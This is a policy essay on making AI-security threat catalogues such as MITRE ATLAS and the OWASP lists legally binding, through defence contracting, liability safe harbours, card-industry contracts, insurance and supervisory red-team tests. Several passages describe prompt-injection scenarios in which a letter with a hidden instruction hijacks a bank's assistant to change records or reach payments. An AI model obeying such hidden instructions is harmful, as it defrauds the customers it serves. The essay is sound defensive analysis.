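A framework can become binding without going through a standards committee if a customer writes it into a contract or a court uses it to judge whether a company took enough care. Both have happened with ordinary security guidance. For AI, the US Congress has gone furthest toward making one binding, through military purchasing, but it set no deadline for the rules that would bind contractors.

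### Purchasing by the US government

Companies that choose to sell to the US government must accept the terms of the contract, which is how a NIST document, SP 800-171, came to bind much of the American defence industry. The document lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. NIST cannot enforce it, but the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) requires contractors to follow it.

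The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check that contractors comply, and simplified it in 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The programme first applied to contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year, and those with more sensitive information against all 110 requirements of SP 800-171 every three years.

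Outside assessors were due to start checking many contractors on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended that phase in July. An official quoted in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. The department then asked companies for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, DefenseScoop reported. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined its next steps.

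If a contractor falsely claims in a self-assessment that it meets the requirements, the Justice Department can sue it for defrauding the government. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an article by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted the security clauses without doing the work the clauses required.

Congress took the same route for AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction and several other attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not name any of these three.

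The Pentagon's policy must also address the adoption of "industry-recognized frameworks". The law does not specify which, so the department could choose ATLAS, an OWASP list or something else. The department had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well its policies match such frameworks and where its protection has gaps.

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop a security framework that covers risks including data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. It must then change its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it follow the framework. The framework also protects a model's parameters and training data. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

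The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as possible and extend existing programmes such as CMMC. ATLAS is not mentioned, but NIST's control overlays are part of that series and could bring in material from the catalogues.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its alert *CMMC for AI?* (2026), expects the Pentagon's purchasing power to influence the wider market. If the supplier of the bank's language model also sold to the Pentagon, the bank might get better protection than it could have negotiated itself. But the supplier could also keep a separate, better protected version for the military, and then the bank would gain little.

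According to the alert, Congress also set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. CMMC took more than five years to reach contracts, and at that pace the AI requirements would arrive around 2031. The suspension adds another difficulty, because the Pentagon is supposed to build the AI framework onto a programme it is trying to make lighter.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against slower development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, see a conflict between this requirement and the AI strategy of January 2026, in which the Pentagon declared that "speed wins". They want Congress to check that the Pentagon does this weighing rigorously. A first status update was due to congressional committees on 16 June, but the law does not require its publication.

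### Permission to operate

ATLAS already has some influence on a binding decision inside the Pentagon. Every military computer system, including one that a contractor runs for the department, needs an official's authorisation before use. DoD (2025), a guide for staff preparing AI systems for this decision, "heavily relies on ATLAS" to identify threats and matches them to controls in the catalogue that military systems must use.

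The guide is optional, and a system's owner can adapt the controls. But the owner must record any departures in the system's security plan, and the official can refuse authorisation if the remaining risk is too high. So a team that ignored a well-known ATLAS technique might have to explain why. The guide does not apply retroactively to existing systems, although the Pentagon expects teams to use it in their annual reviews.

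MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* connects ATLAS to the same federal authorisation process. Civilian agencies must also select controls from SP 800-53, so they could use the NIST overlays in a similar way once drafts exist. An agency buying a chatbot could require the supplier to meet the overlay for generative AI, and the supplier would then be contractually bound to follow a document that NIST calls optional.

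### Liability and "reasonable security"

A customer who loses money because an attacker hijacked a bank's AI assistant might sue the bank for negligence. In the United States, the court would ask whether the bank had taken reasonable care. The customer's lawyer could point out that OWASP ranks prompt injection first and that ATLAS has recorded it in real systems. The bank would then find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

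Following common practice would help the bank but might not be enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios and their crews missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The bank could likewise be held liable for letting its assistant make payments without confirmation, even if its competitors did the same.

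Some US states offer companies more certainty. Since November 2018, a company sued in Ohio over a data breach has had a defence if it had a suitable security programme. Ohio was the first state to reward good security in this way instead of punishing companies for failing to follow a particular framework, according to LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code requires the company to maintain and follow a written programme that contains administrative, technical and physical safeguards and reasonably conforms to an industry-recognised framework.

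Ohio's law lists the frameworks a company can follow to qualify for the defence, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 series and the payment card standard (National Law Review, *Ohio Gives Breach Safe Harbor for Companies with Written Data Security Program*, 2018). The law does not require companies to follow any of them, but a company that follows none cannot use the defence.

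Other states have followed with laws that offer different legal protections. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) groups these protections into defences against claims, protection from class actions and limits on damages, and names Oklahoma as the latest state to pass such a law. Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) describes a Texas law, passed in June 2025, that protects certain businesses from punitive damages. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas law the weakest of these laws because it covers only small businesses and leaves them liable for ordinary damages.

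Ohio's list includes neither ATLAS nor any OWASP list. A company could try to rely on NIST's Cyber AI Profile, since it adapts a listed framework, but a court would have to decide whether an optional supplement counts. The defence also covers only data breaches. It might help if a hidden instruction made the assistant send out customers' records, but not if a broker poisoned the loan scorer and the bank then refused honest applicants.

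Texas has a separate AI law, in force since January 2026, that comes closer to a safe harbour for AI. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised AI framework. But the law mainly bans harmful uses, such as deliberate discrimination, and does not require anyone to secure a model.

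Safe harbours appeal to legislators because they can encourage better security without technical rules or paid inspectors. But a customer whose data leaked may get less compensation, or none, because the bank followed a framework that nobody has shown to prevent such leaks. Texas reduces this problem by still allowing ordinary damages, though this also reduces the reward for following a framework.

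### Contracts and insurance

The payment card industry uses contracts to make a security standard binding. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies support PCI DSS, a common standard for protecting card data. They require the banks that process card payments to enforce it, and those banks include it in their contracts with shops. A shop that doesn't comply may have to pay penalties or stop taking cards.

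The standard's early versions drew on OWASP's Top 10 for web applications. Version 1.2, from 2008, repeated the ten risks in the then-current list and told companies to switch to the newer list whenever OWASP revised it. OWASP's volunteers could therefore change what shops had to do without a new decision by the card companies. In 2010, version 2.0 cited OWASP as only one of several examples of sources of good practice. The 2022 version describes the main types of attack in its own words.

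Since January 2010, Nevada law has required businesses that take payment cards there to comply with the current version of the card standard. OWASP, a volunteer group, published a new Top 10 that April, while version 1.2 of the standard still applied, so on paper its update changed those businesses' legal duties.

PCI DSS covers systems that handle card data, and the 2022 version came out before ChatGPT. Its wording on injection was meant for SQL injection and similar attacks, but it is broad enough that an assessor could stretch it to cover instructions hidden in a letter.

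The bank could put OWASP's 2026 list into its contract with the model supplier without waiting for the card companies to act. A clause that only required the supplier to "comply with the OWASP Top 10" would achieve little, because the list describes risks and sets no level of protection. A more useful clause would require the supplier to test the model for the relevant risks on the list, using attackers who adapt, give the bank the results, and warn it before changing the model. A large supplier may refuse such terms from a single bank, whereas the card companies could impose theirs because a shop that rejected them could not take their cards.

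Insurers have similar leverage over their customers because they can ask about security before selling a policy. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel International Control Services' policy over the company's claim that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. According to Travelers, the company protected only its firewall that way, and an attacker had got into a server. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

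For AI, an insurer could ask whether an assistant can make payments without confirmation or change records after reading outside text, and it could check the answers after an attack. Asking "Do you follow ATLAS?" would be less useful, because companies with very different practices could all say yes.

### Supervisors who require attacks

Financial supervisors can require a bank to test its defences against a realistic attack. The Bank of England introduced such tests, called CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. DORA now requires banks selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

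A specialist firm first studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, and a red team carries them out against its live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test. Afterwards, the red and blue teams go through the attacks together, and the bank sends the authority a plan for fixing the weaknesses they found. The authority certifies that the bank carried out the test properly, not that its systems are secure.

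Testers often use ATT&CK to describe each step. The bank can then see, for example, that its staff noticed the stolen password but missed the move from one computer to the next. ATT&CK is useful here because the intelligence firm, the testers and the bank's staff all know its terms, but it has no legal force.

These tests could include attacks on a model without any change to the law, if the model supports one of the bank's critical or important functions. ATT&CK itself has included prompt injection since October 2026, and DORA's detailed rules allow one scenario to be based on a possible future threat instead of current intelligence. The red team could send the bank's assistant a letter containing a hidden instruction and try to reach the payment system through the assistant. If the attack involved the model supplier's systems, the supplier would have to take part. Several banks that use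 the same supplier could share one test.

The method is too expensive for most companies, and supervisors reserve it for the more important institutions. Three years between tests is also too long for a language model that the supplier may replace several times before the next one, so a bank would need cheaper tests after each update. The Department of War has included "threat-informed testing" in its new approach to cybersecurity risk, which suggests that the idea can work outside banking.

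### What a future rule could borrow

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) distinguishes AI that is part of a larger system, AI that helps a person, and AI that acts by itself, because each needs different oversight. In a 2024 paper for the next US administration, MITRE suggested an executive order requiring AI systems to be auditable, with standards for the records they keep. These records would be easier to compare if companies used the same names for the attacks they found.

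A legislator could go further and require companies to keep a threat model based on a specified version of a threat catalogue. For every technique in the catalogue, the company would have to say whether it applies, which control addresses it, and how it tested that control. It would also have to give a reason for leaving any technique out. The military guide already works similarly, since teams start from a list of threats and record where they depart from the suggested controls.

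This duty would add less work than it might seem. If the bank spent 15 minutes on each of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 release of ATLAS, the first pass would take about 25 hours. Before that release, MITRE had been adding four or five techniques a month, so keeping up would take roughly another hour a month. Building and testing the controls would take far longer, but the bank should be doing that anyway. An inspector could pick a few techniques and ask for the evidence, which is easier than judging in the abstract whether the bank's security is "appropriate".

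Legislators could also ask for the attack technique in incident reports. DORA's reporting form already has a field for the attacker's methods, with options such as phishing, ransomware and supply-chain attacks, but none for an attack on a model. A bank would have to report a hijacked AI assistant as "other", or by its result, as data theft or manipulation. Supervisors would have trouble finding such cases in the reports.

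A few more fields would fix this. The table shows how the bank might fill them in after a fraudster used a letter to change customers' phone numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Catalogue and release | ATLAS 2026.05 |
| Techniques | AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection), AML.T0053 (use of an agent's tools) |
| Certainty | Confirmed from the chat log |
| Way in | Document uploaded by a customer |
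| Result | Changed phone numbers, no payments |
| What stopped the attack | A customer noticed the change and called the bank |
| Earlier failed attempts | 37 |

The company should not have to name a technique in its first report, due within a day or so, because it may not yet know whether an attacker was involved. The final report is a better place to name it, and "unknown" has to be an acceptable answer, because otherwise staff will guess and their guesses will end up in the statistics.

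Coded reports would also help explain why prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's list but so low in the incident data. A count of failed attempts would show whether good defences are the reason, although companies can't report attacks they never notice.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information on AI security threats. The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence act include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, according to Basumallik and colleagues. These reports would probably stay confidential, but they could show whether a common set of codes works before legislators impose one on companies.

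Recorded attacks could also become compulsory tests. A rule might require the bank to repeat the attack in every ATLAS case study that resembles its system, such as the one on injected bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company would be embarrassed to fall for an attack that MITRE had described a year earlier. But developers can train a model to refuse the published examples without making it much safer. Nasr and colleagues showed this with defences that looked nearly perfect against known attacks. Testers would need at least as much time for their own attacks, which the company should not know in advance.

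### Objections to citing a catalogue in law

Legislators who cite a catalogue have to decide whether the law refers to the latest release or a fixed one. If it refers to the latest, MITRE's or OWASP's editors can change companies' duties without a vote, a hearing or an appeal, but a fixed release becomes outdated. US federal agencies have little choice in their own regulations, because a reference to an outside document covers only the edition they approved.

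The Pentagon's contract clause originally required contractors to follow the version of SP 800-171 in force when the department asked for bids. In May 2024, shortly before NIST published Revision 3, the department fixed the requirement at Revision 2, which it still used for CMMC more than two years later. This spared contractors a sudden change, but they now prepare for assessments against a version that NIST has replaced.

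As a compromise, Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.03* refers to the "current version" of each framework but gives companies time to adapt. A company that combines several frameworks has a year after the latest revision to comply, according to FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code Title XIII. Commercial Transactions § 1354.03*. Automatic updates are easier to accept in Ohio because the defence is optional. For a compulsory rule, a regulator could approve one release of ATLAS each year after a short consultation.

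What companies have to do with the list also matters. A new entry could cost them millions if they must block every technique, but would take them only an hour or two if they must just consider each technique and record their decision. Under that lighter duty, a mistake by the editors does little damage. An attack missing from the approved release would still fall under a general duty such as Article 15.

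Critics will say that companies will treat any official list of attacks as a checklist. The bank could write "not applicable" or "guardrail installed" in 101 rows and stop thinking about the fraudster. Inspectors can discourage this by asking for test results. The Pentagon planned to use outside assessors for this reason, but suspended the plan because of the cost to small businesses. A regulator could limit outside checks to systems that can do serious harm, and let small companies with simple chatbots assess themselves. Some of those companies will fill in the form carelessly, though they may still learn about an attack they had never heard of.

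Security vendors could also try to shape a catalogue that has legal force. They already contribute many of the entries, and they would have more to gain if customers had to respond to each one. Non-profit publishers have an interest too. When Texas recognised the CIS Controls, a list of security measures, in its safe-harbour law, CIS, the non-profit that publishes them, praised the state's example in a press release, *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*.

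A regulator could let vendors contribute, since they include some of the people who know the attacks best, but require all contributors to disclose their products. It could also leave out entries that nobody has demonstrated on a realistic system. ATLAS's maturity ratings would help identify these, although a regulator that accepted only attacks already used by criminals would learn about each new method too late. The duty to consider an attack should never specify a product, so that a bank, for example, can remove a payment tool instead of buying a filter.

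The publisher could also run out of money. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE board that its government contract to run CVE and related programmes would expire the next day. MITRE expected vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response to suffer if it lapsed. CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment. Members of the board announced a foundation to make CVE less dependent on one government, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May.

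A pause in ATLAS would do less immediate harm than a long interruption to CVE, which would have caused trouble almost at once. The bank could keep using the last ATLAS release for its threat model, and supervisors could keep accepting ATLAS codes. But nobody would add new attacks, and companies might invent their own names for them.

ATLAS's data are public, so another organisation could continue the catalogue from a copy. A law could prepare for this by letting the regulator name a successor and archive every approved release. The regulator could also help fund the catalogue, which seems fair if it requires companies to use it. Sharing the cost among several governments would be safer than relying on one, but they would have to agree on who appoints the editors.
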